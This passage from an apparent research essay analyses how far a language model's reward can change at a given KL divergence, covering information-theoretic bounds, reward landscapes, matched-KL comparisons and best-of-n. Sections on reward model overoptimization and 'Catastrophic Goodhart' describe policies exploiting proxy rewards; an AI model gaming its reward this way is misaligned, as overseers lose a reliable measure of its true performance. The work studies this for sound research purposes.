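Pinsker's inequality ignores the checkpoint's own score, and a sharper limit takes it into account. Suppose someone turns each completion into a pass or a fail by tossing a coin that lands on "pass" with probability r(y). The pass rate then equals the mean reward. Applying the same rule to the completions of two policies can't increase the KL between them, so the KL between the two pass/fail distributions is at most the KL between the policies. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) contains this result. Solving it numerically for forward KL, KL(checkpoint || changed model), gives these ranges:

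| Checkpoint's mean reward | Possible rewards at 0.02 nats | Possible rewards at 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0005 to 0.044 | 0 to 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 to 0.95 | 0.43 to 1.00 |

If a model scores 0.01, Pinsker's inequality allows a policy 0.02 nats away to score up to 0.11, but the true maximum is 0.044. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) also shows that Pinsker's inequality is much too loose for averages near zero. Policies at low KL from a model that almost always fails will therefore almost always fail too.

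The sharper limit still constrains the score a little beyond 2 nats. At 2 nats, it lets a checkpoint that scores 0.9 fall as low as about 0.08. For KLs above 2, *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)). At 2 nats, this inequality allows the score to change by up to 0.93, so in practice the outer region of a landscape is unconstrained.

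If a checkpoint scores 0.9, then, every model inside the 0.02-nat contour on the kind of map used in *RLVR Reward Landscape* must score at least 0.83, so the regions of low KL and high reward must overlap there. A model outside the contour could still score higher, but only by up to 0.1, and that margin shrinks as training raises the checkpoint's score. The argument so far does not require models outside the contour to score badly.

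### What random noise does to reward

The outer models score badly because of how the grid reaches them. Let R(θ) be the mean reward at weights θ, g its gradient and C the matrix of its second derivatives. For a small change d,

R(θ + d) ≈ R(θ) + g·d + ½ d′Cd

Now let d be random noise with standard deviation s on every weight. The term g·d is as likely to be positive as negative, and it averages to zero, which leaves

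expected change in reward = ½ s² tr C

The expected KL, as derived earlier, is ½ s² tr F, where F is the Fisher information matrix. Both grow with the square of the noise, and dividing the first by the second removes s:

expected change in reward = (tr C / tr F) × expected KL

If random noise lowers reward on average, reward falls linearly as KL rises, as long as the approximations hold. If the ratio of reward change to KL is −0.5, noise that causes 0.1 nats of KL lowers reward by 0.05, and noise that causes 0.2 nats lowers it by 0.1.

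The same thing happens on a two-dimensional slice. In a large model where many weights matter, two random axes have nearly the same curvature, and both the KL and the loss of reward are close to multiples of α² + β², the squared distance from the centre of the grid. If that were all, the correlation between KL and reward would be exactly −1. The gradient adds a tilt to reward. As in the earlier example of a sloping reward surface, the tilt is uncorrelated with KL and only dilutes the relation:

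correlation = −√( V_curve / (V_curve + V_tilt) )

V_curve and V_tilt are the variances in reward across the grid due to the curvature and the tilt, respectively. The correlation is −0.95 if the tilt contributes a tenth as much variance as the curvature, and −0.71 if they contribute equally.

A strongly negative correlation between reward and KL therefore requires only that random changes to the weights lower the checkpoint's reward and that reward happens to have little slope along the two axes. It doesn't require reinforcement learning, so a model trained entirely by imitating examples should show the same pattern on a task it does well.

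The checkpoint needn't be a local optimum either, since a random slice can make a saddle point look like a peak. In *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, Böttcher and Wheeler (2022) drew 10,000 random slices through the saddle point of a test function, and only about 0.5% showed a saddle.

They found the same problem in two image classifiers, where the aim is a low loss instead of a high reward. On random slices, both trained networks appeared to sit at the bottom of a valley. The researchers then used the directions of strongest upward and downward curvature as axes. For one network, DenseNet-121, the new map contained a point whose training loss was less than a tenth of the lowest value on the random slice. That point had a high loss on test images, so it was not a better classifier. But from the random slice alone, one would have concluded that no nearby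 point had a lower training loss.

### A possible explanation for the timing

The noise argument may also help explain why the correlation in Adewuyi's run became negative in the first few steps of training. A low-scoring checkpoint's reward cannot fall much, and noise can even raise it.

In the one-weight model from earlier, p is the probability of a correct answer and the weight is its log-odds. F is then p(1 − p) and C is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), so the ratio of C to F is 1 − 2p. On average, noise lowers expected reward by 0.8 per nat at p = 0.9, has no effect to this order at p = 0.5, and raises it by 0.8 per nat at p = 0.1, where the model is usually wrong.

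Real tasks have many possible wrong answers, which lowers the accuracy at which the correlation between reward and KL turns negative. Suppose a model chooses among several answers, is right 30% of the time, and has independent noise added to each answer's score. With a single wrong answer, reward rises by 0.4 per nat of KL, but with 70 equally likely wrong answers it falls by about 0.13 per nat, because the noise tends to raise one of them above the right answer. Sorting names is closer to the second case, so the correlation might turn negative well before the model is right half the time.

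Sampling error also weakens the measured correlation between reward and KL, especially when rewards vary little across the grid. If the true rewards fall linearly with KL and each is measured with a sampling error of 0.01, the correlation is −0.995 when the true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, but only −0.45 when their standard deviation is 0.005.

This explanation is a hypothesis, and it requires reward to have risen enough within those first few steps, which the run's reward curve would show. Its predictions also differ from those of Adewuyi's reading. The untrained model should show a strongly negative correlation at step 0 when scored only on prompts it already answers well, and the final checkpoint should show a weak one when scored only on prompts it nearly always fails. If the correlation depended on the training step even among checkpoints and prompts with the same reward,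 the hypothesis would be wrong, and training would have changed the reward landscape around the model in some other way.

### Three routes to the same weights

Three training runs could end with exactly the same weights in different ways. In the first, reinforcement learning discovered solutions that the original model would almost never have written. In the second, reinforcement learning started from a different model that already produced those solutions fairly often, and made them more frequent. In the third, the model learned without reinforcement learning, by imitating answers from the first run's trained model. Given the same prompts and the same pair of random directions, the three landscapes would be identical, because each point depends only on the weights there and on the task.

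A landscape alone therefore cannot show whether a run explored. Neither can a series of landscapes from successive checkpoints, because a supervised run that passed through the same checkpoints would produce the same series.

In practice, different kinds of training rarely end at the same weights, and runs that explored may tend to end where the reward landscape has a recognisable shape. Establishing this would require mapping multiple runs for which other evidence shows whether they explored, and Adewuyi mapped only one run.

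A defender of the landscape argument can reply that it describes what training can find next, not the route taken so far. Adewuyi asks what training can reach from the current policy, and points out that practical algorithms keep each update within a trust region, a limited neighbourhood of that policy. The next update depends on the current weights, the data and the state of the optimiser, so three identical checkpoints would also have the same prospects if training continued in the same way. On this reading, the thought experiment does not count against the argument.

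The reply would work if training took random steps.

### The best gain at a KL budget

Suppose an update may cause at most e nats of KL. The best small step makes g·d as large as possible while keeping the approximate KL, ½ d′Fd, equal to e. At that step, the direction in which reward rises fastest, g, must be proportional to the direction in which KL rises fastest, Fd. Otherwise a small adjustment could gain reward at no cost in KL. So d = cF⁻¹g for some number c. Putting this into the KL constraint gives c = √(2e / g′F⁻¹g), and the gain is

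g·d = √( 2e g′F⁻¹g )

(If some directions leave the outputs unchanged, F has no inverse. Those directions can't change the reward either, so one can leave them out.)

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced TRPO, an algorithm that takes approximately this step. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that the step may exceed the KL limit or fail to improve the objective, because the formulas for reward and KL are only approximations. TRPO therefore measures both again on the sampled data and, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes, shortens the step until the objective has risen and the KL is within the limit. GRPO doesn't compute F⁻¹g, which takes a lot of computation for a large model, so it will usually gain less than the maximum. But it does follow an estimate of the gradient.

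In the earlier two-weight model, F = diag(100, 0.01). If g = (1, 0.1) and KL is limited to 0.005 nats, the best step changes the second weight by almost 1, barely changes the first, and raises reward by 0.10. Random noise with the same expected KL has a standard deviation of 0.01 on each weight, because even small changes to the first weight raise KL sharply. To first order, this noise typically raises or lowers reward by 0.01, a tenth of the gain from the best step.

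The gap grows with the number of weights. If a million weights affect the outputs equally, the typical first-order change in reward from a random step is a thousandth of the best gain at the same KL. A grid search over two random axes can find only the best mixture of those two directions.

The Countdown measurements of Hoy and colleagues allow a rough estimate for a real language model. Their ES update was mostly noise, and its KL suggests that a random step would need a length of about 117 to cause as much KL as GRPO's update did. That step would move only about 0.2% as far along GRPO's direction as GRPO did. GRPO raised accuracy by about 52 percentage points. If accuracy rose evenly along GRPO's direction, the random step would change it by about 0.1 points, which is far too little to detect with the 2,000 test problems they used.

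Even ES does better than a random step, because it gives more weight to the noise that scored well. Hoy and colleagues derive the share of an update's squared length that lies along the gradient when reward is locally linear. For 30 noisy copies of a model with 4 billion weights, this share is at most about 8 in a billion, which is 32 times the share for pure noise.

The best first-order gain also has a ceiling. The gradient g is the covariance between a completion's reward and the gradient of its log-probability, so g′F⁻¹g can't exceed the variance of the reward among completions for the same prompt, averaged over prompts. For a model that is right half the time on every prompt, this variance is 0.25 and the best first-order gain at 0.02 nats is 0.1, the same as Pinsker's limit. For a model that always fails, the variance and the gain are both zero, so to first order no small step helps.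 This lack of variance is the real obstacle to exploration, and one can measure it by sampling from the checkpoint, without perturbing any weights.

Small steps can add up to a large one. In the one-weight model, about 14 steps of 0.02 nats each are enough to go from 1% correct to 99%, if every step goes in the right direction. So a trust region on each step doesn't stop a policy from eventually doing something its starting point almost never did.

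### Rewards without an upper limit

The limit on reward at a given KL depends on reward being bounded, as it is when a program returns a score from 0 to 1. Learned reward models usually have no maximum score, and neither does a checking program that rewards code for its speedup.

A similar limit applies if high scores are rare enough. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that when the reference policy's rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the change in mean reward is at most √(2σ² KL), where KL is the reverse KL. For σ = 2 and a KL of 0.02 nats, the limit is 0.4. Somewhat heavier tails add a term proportional to KL.

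No limit of this kind exists for heavy-tailed rewards. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a high score falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high mean reward with a reverse KL arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves like the reference almost all the time, but very occasionally writes something with an enormous score.

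For example, suppose the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t², so that one completion in a trillion scores over a million. A policy that raises this share to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to its mean reward. The log-ratio for those completions is about 16, but they are so rare that the KL is only 0.00015 nats. If the reward were between 0 and 1, a KL that small would change the mean by less than 0.01. A map of the unbounded reward could therefore have a sharp peak very close to the checkpoint in KL, or a sharp drop if the extreme scores were negative.

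The danger may be small for existing reward models. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts with two of them, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that wrote the best of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in mean reward but would be 13.35 nats from the original chat model, which would almost never write such text. The name-sorting reward in Adewuyi's study can't exceed 1, so it doesn't have this problem.

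### Equal KL, different reward

Even when rewards are bounded, KL limits how much reward can change but doesn't determine the size or direction of the change. Suppose a model's completions have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. A new policy that draws four completions and keeps the one with the highest reward has a mean reward of 0.8. Keeping the lowest gives 0.2, and keeping the alphabetically first gives 0.5 if alphabetical order is unrelated to reward. When ties are rare, all three policies have a KL of about 0.64 nats from the original, by the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which Mroueh proves for the best of n samples.

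Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out the most that reward can rise. If training charges λ for each nat of reverse KL from the original model, the best possible policy gains exactly

λ × ( forward KL + reverse KL )

If a model starts at 50% correct and the KL penalty has a weight λ of 2.47, the best policy under that penalty is correct 60% of the time. The KL divergences between the starting policy and the best one are 0.0204 and 0.0201 nats, depending on the direction. Multiplying their sum by λ gives the 0.1 gain in accuracy.

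They then compared real training runs with this maximum on two tasks, giving safe answers and summarising text, using learned reward models to score the outputs. Keeping the best of several samples came close to the maximum at every KL they tested. Checkpoints trained with GRPO and PPO gained substantially less reward at the same KL, which means that much of their movement away from the original model did not increase reward.

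## Comparing policies at equal KL

A reward landscape compares models at similar distances in weights, but their KL divergences can differ by orders of magnitude. A matched-KL comparison instead compares the rewards of policies at the same KL from the same reference, however far their weights have moved. If one policy still scores higher than another, how far their outputs have moved can't explain the difference.

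### Rescaling each direction

For a landscape around one checkpoint, the procedure is:

1. Fix the reference policy (here the checkpoint), the prompts, the sampling settings and the direction of the KL. Choose a few target values, such as 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 nats.
2. Choose the directions to compare. These could be a few dozen random ones, the gradient of the reward, and the trained direction, which is the difference in weights between this checkpoint and a later one from the same run.
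3. Take a trial step along each direction and measure its KL. Multiply the length of the step by √(target KL / measured KL), measure again, and repeat until the KL is close to the target.
4. Check the final KL on fresh completions, then measure the reward.

The square root comes from the quadratic approximation, in which KL grows with the square of the step length. If a trial step gives 0.4 nats and the target is 0.1, the next step should be half as long. If that step gives 0.13 nats because the approximation is imperfect, the next factor is √(0.1/0.13), or 0.88. With forward KL, the whole search can reuse one set of completions from the checkpoint. The final length should then be checked on fresh completions, because the search may settle on one that gives the target KL only on the reused set.

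Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, used a similar search to evolve neural networks. Random changes to the weights often broke the networks, so they picked a random direction and searched for the step length that changed the outputs by a chosen amount. They measured this change as a squared difference between outputs instead of a KL divergence, using replayed inputs that the network had already processed.

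They also point out that rescaling changes only the length of a step, so a few very sensitive weights can still cause almost all of the change. Their alternative divides the noise on each weight by the sensitivity of the outputs to that weight, and it worked better, especially in large recurrent networks. A "random direction at 0.1 nats" can therefore mean at least two things, a direction drawn with equal noise on every weight or one drawn with sensitivity-scaled noise. A claim about random directions is more convincing if it holds for both.

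Stepping both ways along each random direction also helps. The average reward of the two models shows how much reward the curvature removes, and half the difference between their rewards shows the slope.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a checkpoint scores 0.60, and a researcher measures reverse KL and reward along five directions. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Direction | KL at weight distance 1 | Reward at weight distance 1 | Weight distance at 0.1 nats | Reward at 0.1 nats |
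|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random A | 0.05 | 0.58 | 1.41 | 0.57 |
| Random B | 0.10 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Random C | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Random D | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Trained | 2.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

At weight distance 1, the correlation between KL and reward over the four random directions is −0.99, and direction D looks much worse than direction A only because its outputs have moved eight times as far in KL. At a KL of 0.1 nats, all four score about the same, and how sensitive a direction was at distance 1 no longer predicts its reward (the correlation is 0.05).

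The trained direction goes from worst to best. At a KL of 0.1 nats, it scores about 0.09 higher than the random directions' average, and KL cannot explain this difference. The difference doesn't show exploration, because sharpening would also raise the score.

### Grouping models that already have measurements

Someone who has already drawn a landscape and recorded every model's KL can match models on KL without building new ones, by sorting them into groups of similar KL and comparing rewards within each group. The groups need to be narrow. If reward falls by 0.3 per nat, two models in a group that runs from 0.05 to 0.5 nats can differ in reward by up to 0.135 because of KL alone.

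Another option is to fit a smooth curve of reward against KL and subtract its prediction from each model's reward. If the curve predicts 0.57 at 0.1 nats and a model there scores 0.66, KL does not explain the remaining 0.09. The fit should use only the random directions, because including the trained models would pull the curve towards them and hide part of the difference. Errors in the KL estimates tend to make the fitted curve too flat.

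Both methods need the two kinds of model to overlap in KL. If the random models all lie above 1 nat and the trained ones below 0.1, the curve is only a guess over the trained models' range. Rescaling takes more rollouts but guarantees the overlap.

### Uncertainty over directions

If 30 random directions at 0.1 nats have a mean reward of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.02, about 95% of new random directions should score between 0.53 and 0.61, so a trained direction at 0.66 stands out clearly. Sampling 10,000 more rollouts along one of the random directions would measure its reward more precisely but wouldn't show how much directions differ. The standard error should therefore come from the spread between directions. The trained direction is also a single observation, and only more training runs can show how typical it is.

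The best random direction has an upwardly biased measured reward because it was selected for having the highest one, which skews its comparison with the trained direction. If 30 random directions are equally good and each measured reward has a standard error of 0.01, the highest will exceed the true value by about 0.02 on average. Scoring that direction again on fresh rollouts removes this bias.

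### Noise in the outputs

Reward may drop along random directions because of something about the model's weights, or because any random disturbance of that size would lower it. Adding noise directly to the outputs helps separate these explanations. For example, one can leave the weights unchanged and replace each token with a random one with probability 0.0002. For 500-token answers, the forward KL is then at most 0.1 nats, and about one answer in ten contains a random token. If every such answer failed, a checkpoint that scores 0.60 would drop to 0.54. If random weight changes with the same forward KL lower reward by about as much as the token noise does, the drop in the landscape can be explained without reference to the weights.

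Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017), in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, compared agents that explore Atari games by sometimes taking a random action, the usual method, with agents that explore through noise added to their weights. They adjusted the size of the weight noise until the KL from the undisturbed policy was similar to what the random actions caused. Across 21 games, weight noise often worked better, particularly in games that reward consistent behaviour, and otherwise did about as well.

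Plappert and colleagues attribute the advantage of altering a network's weights to consistency. The altered network responds the same way whenever the same situation recurs, whereas random actions are unrelated to each other. So two kinds of noise can have different effects at a similar KL. However, they measured how well agents learned, not how reward varies around a finished checkpoint.

### A supervised checkpoint with the same reward

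One can test whether a landscape's shape depends on reinforcement learning by training a second model with supervised fine-tuning until it earns the same reward as the RL-trained model, then comparing the two landscapes at equal KL from each model's own checkpoint. If both show the same pattern, the pattern probably comes from being good at the task.

The two checkpoints should have similar pass rates on each prompt, because matching the average reward may not be enough. A model that solves every prompt 60% of the time scores 0.60, and so does a model that always solves 60% of the prompts and never solves the rest. But the second model's rewards don't vary within any prompt, so to first order no small step can improve it.

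### Two runs that differ only in their seed

The random seed affects which completions a training run samples and often the order of the prompts, so two runs that differ only in their seed will end at different policies. The KL between those policies is a useful unit for comparing algorithms. If a new algorithm's policy is no farther from the old algorithm's policy than a second run of the old algorithm would be, there is little reason to think the new algorithm does anything different.

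For small changes, this KL has a simple formula. If both runs end K nats from the starting model, and their log-ratios against that model have correlation ρ, then

KL between the runs ≈ 2K(1 − ρ)

With K = 0.1 and ρ = 0.8, the runs are 0.04 nats apart, compared with 0.2 nats for two unrelated changes of the same size.

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) used a second training run for comparison. Its method predicts what reinforcement learning would produce for a new reward by combining models already trained on other rewards. The paper divides KL(trained || predicted) by KL(trained || reference), where the reference is the model before training. A ratio below 1 means that the prediction is closer to the trained model than the reference is.

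In their second runs, the gain in reward typically differed from the first run's by 12% with GRPO and by 17% with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Chance could therefore easily produce a 10% difference between two methods with one run each. On 325 of 347 prompts in another test, which used a large reward model, their prediction was closer to the trained policy than a second run was.

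*PoEM* also gives a practical reason to rescale. When the combined models had changed in unrelated ways, the changes partly cancelled, so the prediction stayed too close to the reference and its reward was too low. Hamidieh and colleagues scaled up the combined log-ratio until it was about as large as the individual models' log-ratios. For rewards that mixed the original ones, the median prediction then recovered 83% to 100% of the trained model's gain. The unscaled prediction had looked worse partly because it had moved less from the reference.

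Runs that differ only in seed may not reach the same KL. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that this made runs with a fixed KL penalty hard to compare, so in some experiments they set a target KL and adjusted the penalty coefficient during training. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert explains that each update raises the coefficient by 2% if the KL is at least 20% above the target and lowers it by 2% if the KL is at least 20% below. Smaller deviations cause proportionally smaller changes. Many current recipes for reasoning models have no KL penalty to adjust, so researchers have to match runs afterwards by picking checkpoints from each run that have the same KL.

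### The best reward at each KL

Comparing two policies at equal KL shows which one gets more reward, but not whether either is close to the best possible. Each policy can be judged against the reward-KL frontier, which is the highest reward any policy can reach at each KL from the reference.

To find it for one prompt, let ref be the reference policy, let r(y) be the reward for completion y, and look for the policy π that maximises

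average reward − b × KL(π || ref)

which is the usual penalised training objective with b in place of β. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. The probabilities must sum to one, which introduces a constant λ, and setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − b( ln( π(y)/ref(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

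π(y) = ref(y) exp( r(y)/b ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy multiplies the probability of each completion by exp(r/b) and rescales. A large b leaves the reference almost unchanged, while a small b concentrates probability on the completions with the highest reward. No other policy with the same reverse KL can earn more, because it would then have a higher value of the objective too. Lowering b from a very large number towards zero therefore traces out the whole frontier.

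The slope of the frontier at the best policy is b. If an extra nat of KL gained more than b units of reward, the gain would exceed the penalty and moving further would be better, and if the last bit of KL had gained less than b per nat, moving back would be better.

Suppose the reference solves a prompt with probability 0.2, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The best policy with accuracy a has a reverse KL of

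a ln(a/0.2) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/0.8)

which gives these values in nats:

| Accuracy | Slope b | Least reverse KL | Least forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.223 | 0.193 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.832 | 0.832 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 1.540 | 3.186 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.609 | infinite |

Gains become more expensive as accuracy rises. Going from 0.2 to 0.5 takes 0.223 nats, and the next 0.3 takes another 0.609.

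A comparison must use one direction of KL throughout, as the forward KL column shows. The two directions agree at 0.8 only because 0.2 and 0.8 sum to 1. Suppose a model is right half the time and has a forward KL of 0.193 nats. The highest accuracy possible at a reverse KL of 0.193 nats is 0.48, so plotting the model's forward KL against the reverse KL frontier would make it look better than the best possible policy at that KL.

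With several prompts, the best policy at a given average KL uses the same b for all of them. For example, if one prompt has a pass rate of 0.2 and another has 0.8, setting b to 0.72 raises the rates to 0.50 and 0.94, an average of 0.721, at an average KL of 0.152 nats. Using a KL of 0.152 nats on each prompt gives an average of only 0.712, because reward rises more per nat on the harder prompt.

The frontier also gives a precise meaning to falling short. An identity in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) implies that, when a policy has the same reverse KL from the reference as the frontier policy,

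shortfall in reward = b × KL(policy || frontier policy)

For example, a policy might move 0.223 nats and still solve the first prompt only 20% of the time. It falls 0.3 short of the frontier, so its KL divergence from the frontier policy must be 0.3/0.72, or about 0.42 nats.

If the checkpoint in the invented example solves every prompt 60% of the time, the best possible policy at a KL of 0.1 nats scores 0.81, a gain of 0.21. The trained direction gains 0.06, which is a little under 30% of that. Some of the remaining gain may be unreachable with any setting of the weights, because the frontier includes every possible policy, even those the model can't represent.

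When a program marks answers right or wrong, the frontier depends only on the reference's pass rate on each prompt, so estimating it takes little compute. For graded rewards, one can estimate the frontier by sampling many completions from the reference and reweighting them by exp(r/b). This estimate fails on prompts where the sample contains no good completion, because reweighting can't add one.

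### How Gao and colleagues used such plots

Plots of reward against KL became common in work on learned reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a policy can optimise an imperfect reward before the true reward falls. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. They used its labels on pairs of answers to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

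They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the reverse KL from the initial policy, and fitted

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy model. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000 (a KL of about 6 nats). They then tested it with n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats), and it still predicted the gold score well.

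Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach a given improvement and before the gold score began to fall. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, so its KL grows roughly with ln n. In reinforcement learning, they say, each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and without a penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike.

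Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL. It worked like stopping training early, although this result may depend on the training settings.

### The KL of best-of-n

Gao and colleagues calculated the KL of best-of-n with the formula given earlier, ln n − (n − 1)/n, rather than estimating it from samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which is better. As n grows, the best-of-n policy approaches one that always gives the better output, so its KL approaches ln 2, or 0.693 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit.

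The formula is nearly exact when every completion is very improbable, n isn't too large and ties in reward are rare. Gao and colleagues scored long answers with a model that gives fine-grained scores, so the error probably has little effect on their curves. RLVR is different, because a program that returns only 0 or 1 produces ties all the time. For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.2, choosing at random among the correct samples gives:

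| n | Accuracy | Actual reverse KL | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.365 | 0.636 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 1.442 | 1.835 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.609 | 3.175 |

For this prompt, best-of-n lies exactly on the frontier for every n, because it changes only the balance between correct and incorrect answers. The formula would make best-of-16 appear to use more KL than a perfect policy needs. A trained model could then seem more efficient than best-of-n when it is less efficient.

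Here too, the bound depends on the direction of the KL. Mroueh gives an upper bound of n − 1 − ln n for forward KL. At n = 16 this is 12.2 nats, compared with 1.8 for reverse KL.

### Recent uses of reward-KL plots

Researchers still use these plots to compare training methods. Amini and colleagues trained models with two estimators of the KL gradient and counted how often each kind appeared on the Pareto frontier, the set of trained models for which no other model has both a higher reward and a lower KL. Models trained with the Rao-Blackwellised estimator appeared there significantly more often. A Pareto frontier contains only the best of the models that were trained, so it can lie well below the reward-KL frontier. A model can also appear on the Pareto frontier only because noise made its estimated reward too high or its estimated KL too low.

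Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended the experiments of Gao and colleagues to ask how the useful amount of KL depends on the data behind the reward model. In their mathematical model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a proxy learns about them from M comparisons between answers. The gain in true reward at a reverse KL of at most K can't exceed

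σ √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. For small K, the limit is the square-root one given earlier for rewards with normal tails. Once K passes ln(1 + 2pM), a larger KL budget no longer raises the limit, because the comparisons contain too little information about which answers are best.

They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and applied both best-of-n and exponential reweighting to the same answers. This suits a matched comparison because neither method can benefit from luckier samples. The best true reward rose roughly with the square root of ln M under both methods.

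Aouad and colleagues computed the KL of the reweighted policies exactly for each set of answers. A policy restricted to 8,192 equally weighted answers can have a KL of at most ln 8192, or about 9 nats, so this approach can't represent policies that have moved further.

The limit set by M comes from learning rewards from comparisons. A correct checking program has no such limit, so in RLVR the frontier set by pass rates is the more relevant standard.

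### Equal KL but different kinds of change

Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much optimisation different algorithms have done. Some changes to a policy are unrelated to the reward and raise KL without affecting the score, while some small, targeted changes alter behaviour substantially at low KL.

This is a sound objection to treating KL as a measure of effort or progress. It matters less for a matched-KL comparison, which measures how much reward each policy has gained for the same KL and doesn't assume that two policies at 0.1 nats have had the same amount of optimisation. Such a comparison can detect a difference in how efficiently two methods use KL. But the objection rules out the stronger conclusion that policies at equal KL have changed in the same way or explored equally.

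In *PoEM*, the rescaled predictions for models trained with DPO recovered most of the trained model's reward, but they were closer to the trained model than the starting model was in only 13 of 32 cases. The predicted and trained models therefore behaved differently, despite having similar rewards and changing by similar amounts.

Conversely, models can change their behaviour in similar ways while their weights move in unrelated directions. Hamidieh and colleagues trained 20 models on different rewards. The weight updates were nearly perpendicular, but the models' log-ratios varied along only about half as many directions as the rewards did. For two policies at equal KL, the correlation between their log-ratios on a shared set of completions is therefore a better test of similarity than the angle between their weight updates. That correlation could help settle whether evolution strategies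 and GRPO made the same useful change in the experiments of Hoy and colleagues, where the angle was almost 90 degrees.

Other quantities are worth matching, or at least reporting, alongside KL, most obviously answer length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) plots models' win rate over human-written answers as a function of KL, with and without a correction for length during training. The correction changed the best win rate at each KL but didn't stop the win rate from falling at high KL. Models with a small KL budget also relied more on length. If two policies at 0.1 nats write answers of 300 and 900 tokens, the difference in reward may come from having more tokens to work with.

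Entropy, which measures how varied a policy's completions are, can differ too. The frontier policy keeps the relative probabilities of completions that earn equal rewards. If the reference solves a problem by one method 19% of the time, by another 1% of the time, and otherwise fails, the frontier policy with perfect accuracy uses the two methods 95% and 5% of the time. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a weak KL penalty and equal rewards for correct answers, the best policy tends to concentrate on one kind of good answer, whichever direction of KL is used.

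Graded rewards can narrow a policy further. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) considers a reference that uses the best strategy with probability ν, where that strategy earns at least Δ more than any other. The frontier policy then uses it with probability at least

ν / ( ν + (1 − ν) exp(−Δ/b) )

For a given ν, the probability of the best strategy depends only on the ratio Δ/b. With ν = 0.2 and Δ = 1, it reaches 0.8 when b is 0.36. If the best strategy is better by only 0.05, it reaches 0.8 when b is 0.018. A policy on the frontier may therefore put little probability on strategies that are almost as good, so comparing entropies or counting distinct correct solutions adds information beyond reward and KL.

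KL on other tasks also matters, because ES and GRPO differ in how much they change the policy outside the training task. Two policies that are both 0.1 nats from the checkpoint on maths prompts might be 0.01 nats and 1 nat from it on chemistry prompts.

Matching on more quantities doesn't always improve a comparison. If training produces a method that takes longer to write out, comparing only answers of equal length would remove part of the effect under study. Matching on entropy has the same problem if new solutions make a policy's answers more varied. It is safer to match on KL first, report the difference in reward, and then show how much of it remains after also matching on length or entropy. If the difference disappears at equal length, further experiments would be needed to tell whether the longer answers contain new reasoning or more of the same reasoning.

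## A disputed landscape: task experts near pretrained weights

In a 2026 dispute, noise in a model's outputs served as a control for noise in its weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, mapped the accuracy of randomly perturbed language models and concluded that experts at particular tasks surround large pretrained models. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, then got similar gains without changing the model's weights.

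### Accuracy around models of different sizes

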